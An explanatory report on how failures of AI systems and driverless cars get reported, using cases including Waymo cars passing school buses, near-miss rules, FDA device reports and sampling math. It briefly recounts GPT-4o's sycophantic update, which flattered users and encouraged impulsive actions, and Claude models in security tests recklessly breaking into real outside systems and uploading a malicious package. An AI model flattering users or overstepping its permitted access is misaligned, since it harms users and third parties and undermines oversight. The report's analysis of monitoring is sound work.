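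| A model deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke deception | SB 53 excludes such tests, and nobody is harmed |
| A driverless car blocks an ambulance without touching anything | There is no crash, and nobody is hurt |
| A car with driver assistance dents a parked car | No one is hurt, no airbag deploys, and the rule on lesser crashes covers only driverless cars |

In July 2026 NHTSA demanded that autonomous vehicle companies stop their cars from driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*). NHTSA can investigate events other than crashes, but its crash reports don't cover those events, so it has to learn of them in other ways, such as from fire departments, complaints or the press.

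OpenAI's improvised message board on public websites falls outside the AI Act's four outcomes, on Hennis's reading. It also would not clearly meet any of California's definitions, because it did no known harm and using public websites does not in itself deceive the developer.

Many near misses with chatbots and agents are therefore visible only to the companies involved, and sometimes not even to them.

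### Should near misses be reportable?

Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of CSET favour including near misses in a mandatory reporting scheme. The main argument for this is that whether a failure causes harm often depends on luck. If an agent deletes a database, its fault is the same whether or not a backup happens to exist. Under a threshold based on harm, the regulator would learn of the deletion only if there was no backup.

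Consumer groups also want the law to require companies to report. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential to NHTSA's work. Under a voluntary scheme, careful companies would submit the most reports and might look the most dangerous.

Reporting also burdens companies and regulators. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, asked NHTSA to count the five-day deadline in business days and questioned its estimates of how much time reporting takes. NHTSA refused the extra time, but it also refused to require reports of near misses, saying they would increase the burden. It added that in its experience, even minor "fender bender" crashes were less likely to yield useful information than the crashes it still collects reports on.

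NHTSA's own figures give an idea of the cost. It expects 9,574 reports a year, each of which takes a company about two hours to prepare. Its analysts need 15 minutes for three-quarters of them and an average of two hours for the rest, which comes to 6,582 hours a year, or about three full-time analysts. Suppose companies also had to file ten near-miss reports for every report they file now, with the same effort for each:

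| | Reports a year | Company hours | NHTSA hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Now** | 9,574 | About 19,000 | About 6,600 |
| **With near misses** | 105,314 | About 211,000 | About 72,400 |

NHTSA would need about 35 analysts. The estimate for companies is uncertain, however, because the statement NHTSA plans to print on the form gives a time of only 30 minutes. Driverless cars also record much of their data automatically, so a near miss that software detected and coded might take far less than two hours to report. The objection that near-miss reports would take too much work is much stronger if a person has to write and read each one.

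The number of near misses would depend mainly on the definition, as it did for close encounters around Washington National Airport. A driverless car that brakes for a cyclist has avoided a collision, but it is also working as intended. A company required to report every "event that could have caused harm" might reasonably report almost nothing or almost everything.

The FDA's rule on device malfunctions offers a compromise, because it bases reporting on the harm a failure could cause if it happened again rather than the harm it caused. A similar rule for AI would exclude a misspelt name or a broken link. But the FDA still receives hundreds of thousands of malfunction reports a year, and it depends on companies to judge the danger correctly.

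The evidence so far is mixed on whether the extra reports would be worth the effort. Adding non-serious drug reactions to the European database improved detection only slightly, but that test looked for known side effects, and AI systems can fail in ways that nobody has listed yet. NHTSA did not publish an estimate of how many hazards it would miss without near-miss reports, so its decision rests on the reporting burden and its staff's experience. That experience is less relevant to near misses, which the order has never covered, than to minor crashes, which companies used to report.

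Fear of punishment could also undermine a mandatory scheme, as it did the FAA's first reporting programme. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but US pilots who report their mistakes get stronger protection. Without similar protection, an AI company might discourage its staff from recording near misses, and a duty to report would then leave even the company with less information.

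### What news-based databases can add

Public archives such as the AI Incident Database don't depend on legal thresholds, so their editors can include a chatbot's mistake that no law covers, name the company and link to the original coverage. Readers can see each entry without waiting for an annual total. Archives also bring together failures from different companies and industries, whereas a road safety agency or a medical regulator would see only those in its own field.

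NHTSA compares the crash reports it receives with police reports, consumer complaints and news coverage to see whether companies have left anything out. Journalists and other outsiders could check a public archive in a similar way, but not California's reports, which will be anonymous and aggregated.

News coverage is a poor source on ordinary failures, however. No newspaper would report that a chatbot gave one customer the wrong date for returning a lamp, and no journalist would normally hear about an agent that deleted a test database inside a bank. The archives can record such events only if someone discloses them, so a company that publishes its mistakes may have a longer entry than one that hides them. More volunteers or better software for finding articles would not solve this, because nobody writes articles about these failures.

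Archives also seldom have the technical records needed to establish a cause or the usage data needed to calculate a rate. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* uses news reports and official records to follow 16 crashes, one of which caused a minor injury, through an investigation to a recall of 223 vehicles. It also reports Avride's statement that its incidents have steadily declined relative to mileage. To check that, a reader would need to know how many miles Avride's cars drove in each period, which NHTSA does not require in its crash reports.

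## Which patterns in minor AI failures have been caught or missed?

Patterns in small AI failures sometimes come to light even when no rule requires a report. Five cases are well documented, although not every failure in them was minor:

| Case | Who held the records, and in what form | What revealed the pattern | What a total showed, or would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waymo cars pass stopped school buses, 2025–26** | The school district (a video of each violation) and Waymo (vehicle data) | District staff watched the videos, and Waymo saw a rise in one type of event | Fewer violations by all drivers than in earlier years |
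| **ChatGPT flatters its users, April 2025** | OpenAI (conversations, ratings and test scores) | Complaints from users | Good scores and satisfied users |
| **ChatGPT users show signs of mental distress, October 2025** | OpenAI (conversations) | OpenAI looked for signs it had defined | Tiny percentages that represent over a million people |
| **Claude models enter real computer systems, 2026** | Anthropic (records of each test) | Anthropic examined what the models did and why | Four incidents |
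| **AI medical devices malfunction, 2010–23** | Manufacturers (full files) and the FDA (public reports) | Researchers read the written accounts | Hundreds of malfunctions, nearly all from a few products |

### School buses in Austin

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while students were getting off. The agency knew of only that one incident, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and it concluded that similar incidents had very probably happened before.

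The inquiry prompted the Austin Independent School District, in Texas, to review videos from the cameras on its buses' stop arms. The videos showed that Waymo cars had been passing buses illegally since the first week of classes in August. An assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin that bus drivers had not reported anything (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

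Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo, describes a car that drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. By 20 November the district had logged 19 violations, or about 1.5 a week. It demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while students travel to and from school.

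An annual total would have hidden Waymo's violations. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the district hired a company to run a camera programme. Waymo's cars accounted for 24 by mid-January 2026. Even under the Poisson assumption, a count of 7,000 varies by about 84 from year to year by chance, so nobody would have noticed 24 more. The district could pick out Waymo's cars only because it had a separate video of each violation.

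Waymo had also found the problem, in a different way. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, dates the first known event to 22 September. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses with their stop arms out. The rate was an aggregate figure, but it covered only one narrow type of event, so the rise was easy to see.

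The cause was an interaction between a long-standing feature that stops Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles and a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the release, the software wrongly treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in its way, and they drove on. The district could see from its videos that a car had moved off too early, but finding the cause required Waymo's data.

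### Did the repair work?

Waymo installed a correction on its cars between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the school district counted five violations after Waymo assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place.

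Those five violations do not prove that the correction failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. To find out whether it failed, an investigator would need the date of each violation, which the district had, and the software version in each car, which Waymo had.

Waymo and the district also counted different things. Waymo's recall report mentions 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, that Waymo had linked to this fault. The district counted every violation on video, whatever the cause and whether or not the police had issued a citation. Some of the district's earliest cases predate the first event that Waymo traced to the fault, so they may have had another cause.

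The federal agency learned much of this from the district. Waymo did not have to file crash reports on these events, since no car had hit anything. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email of 24 November, Tanya Topka of NHTSA cited the 19 violations and asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school times and whether it had a suitable fix. On 3 December the agency sent a formal request, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to help find similar incidents and establish the extent of the problem. A week later Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 cars it had already updated.

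A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's wrong answer. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Four human-driven cars had already passed the bus, and another passed it after the Waymo.

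A log of violations would record this incident the same way as one in which the software had initiated the move by itself. But a company would fix the software in that case and change how it trains or uses remote staff in this one. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published this account.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete.

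The fact that most of the violations happened after the correction does not show whether they became less frequent. Suppose there were 20 violations in the 10 school weeks before the correction and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it. Then 60% happened afterwards, but the weekly rate fell by half. If the company had also put more cars on the road, the rate per mile would have fallen by more than half.

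NHTSA could do this calculation with the real numbers, but the public can't because the agency's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus without being cited, as happened in the first case Waymo identified.

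### How Waymo can still have fewer crashes

Waymo's crash record over the same period is very good. Waymo calculates that over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. In Austin its rate was 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers, or about 11 crashes instead of 68 over 21 million miles.

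None of the 24 illegal passes caused a crash, so none of them affects these figures. If each pass had a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring somebody, all 24 would add 0.024 expected crashes, too few to visibly change a comparison of 11 with 68. A car can therefore be much safer per mile than a human driver and still have a dangerous fault in a situation it rarely encounters. This is not a case of Simpson's paradox, because the crash rate doesn't measure how the car behaves in that particular situation.

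Asked about school buses after new videos of violations appeared, a Waymo spokesperson told The Independent that the company's cars had 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers, and that their performance around school buses had improved since the software update. The crash comparison could be correct even if performance around school buses had not improved.

A fair comparison with human drivers would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Austin's 7,000 annual violations average about 194 a week, assuming 36 school weeks, and Waymo's 1.5 a week is 0.8% of that. If Waymo's cars made up less than 0.8% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, they committed more violations per encounter than the average driver. A log of violations isn't enough to tell, because it leaves out the cars that stopped.

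Independent researchers also find that Waymo's cars crash less often overall. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. The study examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers across four areas, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study did not cover traffic violations that didn't lead to a crash, and IIHS considers federal data too poor for continuous monitoring as driverless fleets expand.

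### Good test scores for a flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT for most users, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it put too much weight on pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

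Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an *A/B test*, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, people seemed to like the new version. But some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the pre-release tests measured.

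OpenAI released the update because its figures were favourable, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The update reached all users on 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see from their reactions that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

More detailed figures might not have helped. OpenAI could have divided the ratings by country or personality setting, as it later did to trace the goblins, and still have found that people liked being flattered. Suppose that users approve of 790 out of 1,000 answers from the old model and 820 from the new one. One of the extra 30 might praise a user for giving up a prescribed medicine, and it would count as an improvement because the user was pleased with it.

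OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. User approval had therefore helped both to shape the model and to justify its release. The expert testers were useful because they read the answers without relying on that approval.

The testers' unease was still weak evidence, because testers probably find something slightly odd in many updates. OpenAI did not publish how often such doubts were groundless. If one tester's dislike of the tone were enough to stop a release, few updates would go out. After the episode, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when the evidence was qualitative, and would add tests for sycophancy.

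### A small percentage of 800 million people

OpenAI published a different kind of total in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimated how many of ChatGPT's users showed signs of mental distress in a given week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so outsiders could turn the percentages into numbers of people:

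| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

A collection of news stories could not have revealed this scale. The estimates also gave researchers and health services reason to take the subject seriously, since even a small change in how ChatGPT responds could affect hundreds of thousands of people.

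However, the percentages do not measure failures by ChatGPT. A conversation in which a person in crisis gets a careful reply with a helpline number counts the same in the table as one in which the reply makes the crisis worse. The table also cannot show whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's distress, because people who are already in distress may seek it out.

In a separate test on conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's updated model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% shouldn't be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. The standard was also uncertain, since clinicians who judged the model's replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

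Estimates of rare events are sensitive to small detection errors. Suppose that 400,000 of the 800 million users show a certain sign, and that a detector finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It would flag 320,000 people correctly and about 800,000 wrongly, so the published figure would be 0.14% instead of the true 0.05%. A company can correct for this by checking a sample by hand, but outsiders who cannot see the conversations cannot tell how well it has done so. OpenAI warned that such conversations were hard to measure and that its estimates might change.

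Weekly figures also don't show how long people stay in distress. If 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the annual number could range from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were always different people. Readers also can't tell how far the three groups overlap, so the number of people in at least one of them could be from 1.2 million to almost 3 million.

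OpenAI has a good reason not to publish the conversations, which are among the most private people have with an AI. But it could have broken the rates down by age group or conversation length without exposing anyone. Parents could then see whether the signs were more common among teenagers, and engineers could see whether the replies got worse after several hours.

### What the models knew in Anthropic's security tests

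An account of a single event can show how an AI system came to make a mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The incidents were not all minor. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

Testers had told the models they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. A total would have shown four incidents, and a coded entry might have listed the cause as "configuration error". An engineer who read only that entry would fix the test setup and consider the matter closed.

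In its assessment, Anthropic also says that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company therefore judged the behaviour to be misaligned, rather than blaming only the faulty setup. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Concealment would affect the remedy, because developers might teach a reckless model to stop and check, but they also couldn't rely on the reports of a model that hid its actions.

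The accounts are limited as evidence because a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what led to an action, and because Anthropic was assessing its own product. Four cases also cannot show how often Claude ignores such warnings unless Anthropic counts the tests in which a model noticed the same kind of warning and stopped.

### Medical devices with almost no reports

Unlike ChatGPT, most AI medical devices have very few reports. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports in MAUDE to a set of 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, which leaves at most 18 reports for the more than 800 other devices.

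A total for "AI devices" would therefore describe a handful of products and give almost no information about the rest. Some devices without reports may be safe, and others may be little used. But errors may also go unreported because a radiologist treats overruling an AI tool's wrong suggestion as part of the job, or because a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion without realising it.

Babic and colleagues also argue that MAUDE is poorly suited to problems specific to AI, such as *covariate shift*, in which a device's patients differ from those in its training data. A skin cancer tool trained mostly on pale skin might do worse in a clinic where most patients have dark skin. Each missed cancer could look like an ordinary error, and nobody could connect it to the others without a location, which all 943 reports lacked.

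Written accounts have still revealed a pattern that the FDA's broad categories could not. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 MAUDE reports, from 2015 to October 2021, about devices that use machine learning. Problems with the devices accounted for 93% of events, and problems with how people used them for only 7%. But the use problems were about four times as likely to harm a patient. The published percentages imply that roughly 55% of use problems caused harm, compared with 13% of device problems.

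That estimate is rough because 7% of 266 is only about 19 reports. The ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 7. Lyell and colleagues also found that poor input data contributed to 82% of events. This would be useful for a hospital to know before blaming the algorithm, because retraining the AI will not fix a scanner that produces blurred images.

### Patterns that nobody found

These cases cannot show what proportion of patterns go unnoticed, because a pattern has to be found before anyone can describe it. Chance played a large part in some of the discoveries. The Austin district searched its footage only because of an incident in Atlanta, and a district without cameras on its buses would have had no footage to search.

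The cases may also make individual accounts look more useful than they are, because a company that sees an unusual rise on an internal chart and fixes the fault the same afternoon has little reason to publish what happened. Companies may have used totals to catch many such problems before users complained. Thousands of detailed reports may also have sat in company files without anyone learning from them.

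Researchers can sometimes estimate how much they have missed by comparing two searches, a method called *capture-recapture*. Suppose a regulator finds 20 patterns of failure and a team of academics finds 15, with 10 in common. The academics found half of the regulator's patterns. If they also found half of all the patterns that exist, there are 30 in total, and five remain undiscovered because the two searches found 25 different ones.

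The calculation works only if the searches are independent and every pattern is equally easy to find. Neither condition is likely to hold for AI failures. Regulators, academics and journalists often start from the same complaints and news stories, which increases the overlap between their findings and makes the estimate of what they missed too low. If a chatbot gives slightly worse advice to people who write in a less common language, and none of them complains, all three groups could miss the pattern.

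## When is a summary enough, and what must it contain?

A summary is enough when a failure is familiar, its cause is known, and someone outside the company can still get access to the individual records if the pattern changes. Summaries also have advantages, some of which are greater for AI than for drugs or medical devices.

### The case for summaries

Most accounts of minor failures are dull. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Suppose a chatbot maker records 40,000 minor failures in a quarter. At two minutes each, reading every account would take 1,333 hours, or nearly three people's full-time work for the quarter, and a regulator would have other companies' reports to read too. Reviewers who face a constant stream of trivial alerts may also stop paying attention, a problem that Sidhu and colleagues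 call alert fatigue. When Europe began collecting reports of non-serious drug reactions, they helped little and sometimes masked serious signals.

But a regulator can read just a random sample of the material available to it and leave the rest in the company's files.

Privacy is a stronger objection. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and removing their names does not fully protect them. An aviation agency can remove identifying details from pilots' reports and publish the rest, but pilots choose to write those reports, while chatbot users have not agreed to become case studies. A company could redact its accounts of failures, and a law could then restrict access to vetted researchers.

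Companies also have trade secrets. A table of failures by product and customer type could show a competitor where a company is growing and where its product is weak. The regulator could get the exact table immediately, and the public could get a rounded version some months later. But secrecy claims need limits, because manufacturers have used court orders and confidential settlements to hide product defects, as Wei and Heim describe. The rules could require a company to explain each deletion and publish the number of deletions.

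Some details would help attackers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which the company let outside researchers study how people use its Claude models. Anthropic shared most of the categories of misuse that turned up, but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), it edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories it reviewed in each study, and told the researchers why.

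Software companies often keep a security flaw secret until they have fixed it. This works less well for AI, because developers cannot simply patch a model that misbehaves only some of the time, so the secrecy could become permanent. A reasonable compromise is to tell the regulator the method, and to tell the public how many cases there were and what type of safeguard failed.

### Careful companies can look worse

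A company that searches hard for failures will find more of them. Consider two invented companies with 10 million conversations each:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual failures** | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| **Share that the company finds** | 80% | 20% |
| **Failures reported** | 40,000 | 20,000 |

Company A's chatbot fails half as often, but its total is twice as high. If it also had to publish 40,000 accounts of failures, it would give journalists and lawyers far more to quote. Company A might then search less for failures. Wei and Heim note that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records.

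Legal protection can encourage reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports. But protection does not guarantee participation. When the US railway regulator copied aviation's confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined.

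Another remedy is to measure what share of failures each company's monitoring finds. An auditor could add 500 invented failures to a company's logs without telling the staff who monitor them. If company A's monitoring finds 400 of the 500, it probably finds about 80% of real failures too, so the true total behind its 40,000 reports is probably about 50,000. If company B's monitoring finds only 100, the true total behind its 20,000 reports is probably about 100,000. This is a proposal, and it works only if the invented failures are as hard to find as real ones. If they are easier to find, every company's monitoring will seem better than it is, and the estimated totals will be too low.

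### What AI companies can count

Drug and device regulators often don't know how much a product is used, but a company that runs its own chatbot can count every conversation. It can also break down the count by model version, language and product, so it could publish failure rates that device makers would struggle to calculate.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports rates with a denominator, although these rates describe how people use Claude, not how often it fails. The company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% involved requests that broke its election rules. Even a sample this large gives only a rough estimate of how often very rare events occur. If the 0.002% figure comes from that sample alone, it represents about five conversations, and the true rate could plausibly be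 a third as high or more than twice as high.

But developers don't always hold the logs. Some business customers use Claude under an arrangement called zero data retention, in which Anthropic does not keep their conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a system for detecting misuse that will keep its data in cloud storage the customer controls. This protects a bank's secrets, but a regulator who wants the records of a failure at the bank may have to ask the bank rather than Anthropic. A developer that lets anyone download its model normally has no logs of what other people do with it.

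Logs also end when the conversation does. The record of the chatbot's wrong answer about the lamp would not show whether the customer lost any money, so a company that rates severity from logs alone has to guess.

### Summaries that software writes

Anthropic's pilot used a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, which summarises conversations without showing them to the researchers. It works in four steps:

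1. A Claude model reads each conversation in a sample and answers questions that the researchers have written.
2. Software groups similar answers into clusters.
3. The tool drops any cluster with too few users or conversations.
4. Claude writes a short description of each remaining cluster.

Three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR, each used the tool on about 250,000 conversations. They had vetted access only to summaries, which showed the categories and the percentage of conversations in each, and not to individual accounts.

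The answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. If researchers ask Claude to name the problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong. Anthropic warns that this will overstate how often and how seriously things go wrong, and recommends including a "nothing notable" option. Without that option, Claude could report 250 supposed problems for every real one if the true failure rate were 0.4%.

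Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can check the category against the conversation. The researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but those were more casual than Claude's usual traffic, and some questions that had worked well later produced misleading categories. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that bad wording had distorted them.

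The rule against small clusters hides rare patterns. With a minimum of 50 conversations per cluster, a sample of 250,000 can reveal only patterns that occur at least once in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum substantially to protect users. This is sensible for research on common habits, but a new kind of failure usually starts with a few cases, so the rule would hide it when a warning would be most useful.

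### How private are the summaries?

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a local copy of Anthropic's tool with invented medical conversations. They assumed an attacker who could add conversations to the data and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the automated privacy check missed major leaks.

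In a more reassuring outside audit of the pilot, specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed. The two results are compatible because Anthropic considers it impractical to plant conversations in its data. One reason is that Anthropic reveals the sampling period only after a study ends. A quarterly failure report would lose this protection, since everyone would know the dates in advance.

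Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any single conversation can affect the published results. *Urania* (2025) describes a Google tool of the same name that uses this method and builds its summaries from keywords that several conversations share. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used the tool to sort 2.1 million conversations about making and editing images into roughly 800 clusters, without looking at any images or prompts.

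A smaller *privacy budget*, a number written ε, gives a stronger guarantee. Tucker-Ray and colleagues kept the total ε for all their statistics at or below 0.04, which means that adding or removing one conversation changes the probability of any published result by at most about 4%.

Differential privacy usually works by adding random noise to the counts. If a company used a privacy budget of 0.04 on a single count, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 35. That hardly matters for a count of 40,000, but a pattern with 40 cases could easily appear as 5 or 75. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also excluded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. Differential privacy is therefore well suited to publishing large totals, but a regulator needs another way to learn about rare failures.

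### Can software group similar failures?

At the AI Incident Database, human editors decide which incident a new report belongs to. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested software that compares the meaning of a report with the incidents already on file and ranks the likely matches. The right incident was among the software's top three suggestions 98.2% of the time when it had the report's title and full text, but only 77.2% of the time when it had the title alone.

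If the same error rates applied to 40,000 chatbot failures, the software would leave the right group out of its top three for 720 failures if it had the full text, and for 9,120 if it had only the titles. This is a good reason to keep written accounts even if nobody will read most of them, because software can't sort them well without the detail.

The real error rate for chatbot failures would probably be higher, because two failures with the same cause may have nothing obvious in common, while news reports about one incident tend to share names, places and dates. For example, an outdated help page could produce a wrong answer about a lamp in Spanish and another about shoes in English. Accuracy also varied more, from 88% to 95%, when Russo and colleagues added reports to the training data in the order they arrived.

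Every report in the test belonged to an incident already on file, so the test doesn't show whether the software can recognise a new type of failure. A company could have a person review any report that has no close match, but someone would first have to measure how many new types of failure that method misses.

### A layered design

These strengths and weaknesses suggest a design with several layers, in which each kind of record does the job it is best at. Layered reporting is not new. Wei and Heim describe systems for pesticides and nuclear power in which local bodies handle routine incidents and pass on those with wider lessons. For the chatbot maker with 40,000 failures, the layers might look like this:

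| Layer | In the example | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Itemized reports of new failure types** | The first 10 cases of each of 12 new types | The FDA requires the first case for devices; asking for 10 is a proposal |
| **Bundled summaries of known types** | 85 summaries | Yes, for devices since 2018 |
| **Counts by version and setting, with denominators** | A table with 100 rows | Some companies do this voluntarily; a duty for all AI companies is a proposal |
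| **Random sample of narratives** | 915 redacted accounts | Proposal |
| **Retained source records** | All 40,000, in the company's files | Yes, the FDA requires it of device makers |
| **Outside audit** | Checks on all the other layers | Outsiders have audited the privacy of Anthropic's summaries; an audit of failure records is a proposal |

If each account takes two minutes to read and each summary takes ten, a reviewer would need about 49 hours to read the new cases, the sample and the summaries, compared with 1,333 hours to read every account. Nobody appears to have tested the layers together, so the number of hazards they would catch is unknown.

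The bundled summaries need more detail than the FDA asks for. Each one should contain:

- a definition of the failure that is precise enough for a stranger to apply;
- the number of cases, with the dates of the first and last;
- the cause, marked as known, estimated or unknown;
- a breakdown by model version, language and product, with the number of conversations in each;
- how the company found the cases, for example through complaints or automated checks;
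- any change in the definition or the search since the last summary.

The "known, estimated or unknown" label comes from Sidhu and colleagues, who recommend it for initial incident reports because companies often have to report before they finish investigating. The last item on the list matters because a better detector can double a count even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

### How many narratives should a regulator read?

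The size of the sample depends on how rare a pattern the regulator wants to find. If a pattern makes up a share *p* of the failures, the chance that a random sample of *n* accounts misses it completely is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a pattern makes up 1% of failures, the regulator has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one case in a sample of 300 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951). But one odd case among 300 may look like a fluke, and a reviewer is much more likely to notice a pattern after seeing it five times. For a 95% chance of seeing at least five cases, the regulator needs a sample of about 915.

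| Share of failures | Cases among 40,000 | Sample for a 95% chance of at least one | Sample for a 95% chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 2,000 | 60 | 180 |
| **1%** | 400 | 300 | 915 |
| **0.5%** | 200 | 600 | 1,830 |
| **0.1%** | 40 | 3,000 | 9,150 |

A pattern that is ten times rarer needs a sample about ten times larger. The formula slightly overstates the figures in the last row because it allows for drawing the same account twice, which reviewers won't do. The exact figures for 40 cases are about 2,900 accounts to find one case and 8,600 to find five. If a pattern has only four cases, the regulator would have to read about 21,000 accounts for a 95% chance of finding one, and could not find five.

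The total number of failures hardly affects the sample size needed to reveal a common pattern. A company with 4 million failures would still need to supply only about 300 accounts to reveal a pattern that occurs in 1% of failures, so sampling saves the most work at the largest companies.

A regulator can find some rare patterns with less reading if it samples each setting separately. Suppose the chatbot works in 20 languages, and its Welsh version has 400 failures, 40 of which share a fault. A random sample of 1,000 from all 40,000 failures would include one of the 40 on average, and would miss them all about 36% of the time. If the regulator instead reads 50 accounts from each language, which is still 1,000 in total, it can expect to see five of the 40 and has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one. To estimate the overall share of each type of failure from this sample, it would have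 to give more weight to languages with more failures.

This works only if someone has recorded the language. It also doesn't help with a fault that affects four people scattered across 20 languages. In such cases, a regulator depends on the rule that companies report new types of failure individually, or on a user who complains.

### When to return to itemized reports

The FDA's five conditions for device summaries can be adapted to AI:

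| FDA condition | Possible trigger for AI | When summaries could resume |
|---|---|---|
| The company must act urgently to prevent substantial harm | The company switches off a feature or restores an older model in an emergency | When the regulator accepts the remedy |
| The company recalls a device because of a health risk | The company changes or withdraws a model because of a safety fault | When enough use has passed to show that the repair worked |
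| The FDA finds a public health issue | The regulator names a type of failure that all companies must report individually | When the regulator gives notice |
| The FDA excludes a manufacturer | An audit finds that a company's summaries are unreliable | When a later audit finds them reliable |
| A new type of malfunction occurs | A failure's cause or circumstances match no type on file | After ten cases and an explanation of the cause |

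All of these triggers are proposals. The one for repairs could depend on the amount of use rather than a date. If a fault does not recur in *n* uses, a regulator can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. Suppose a driverless car used to illegally pass one in every 1,000 stopped school buses. After 3,000 encounters without a violation, the regulator could conclude that the rate had fallen. To show a fall to a tenth of the old rate, the company would need 30,000 encounters without a violation. A month without violations during the school holidays would not be evidence of a repair, because the car would meet few or no stopped school buses.

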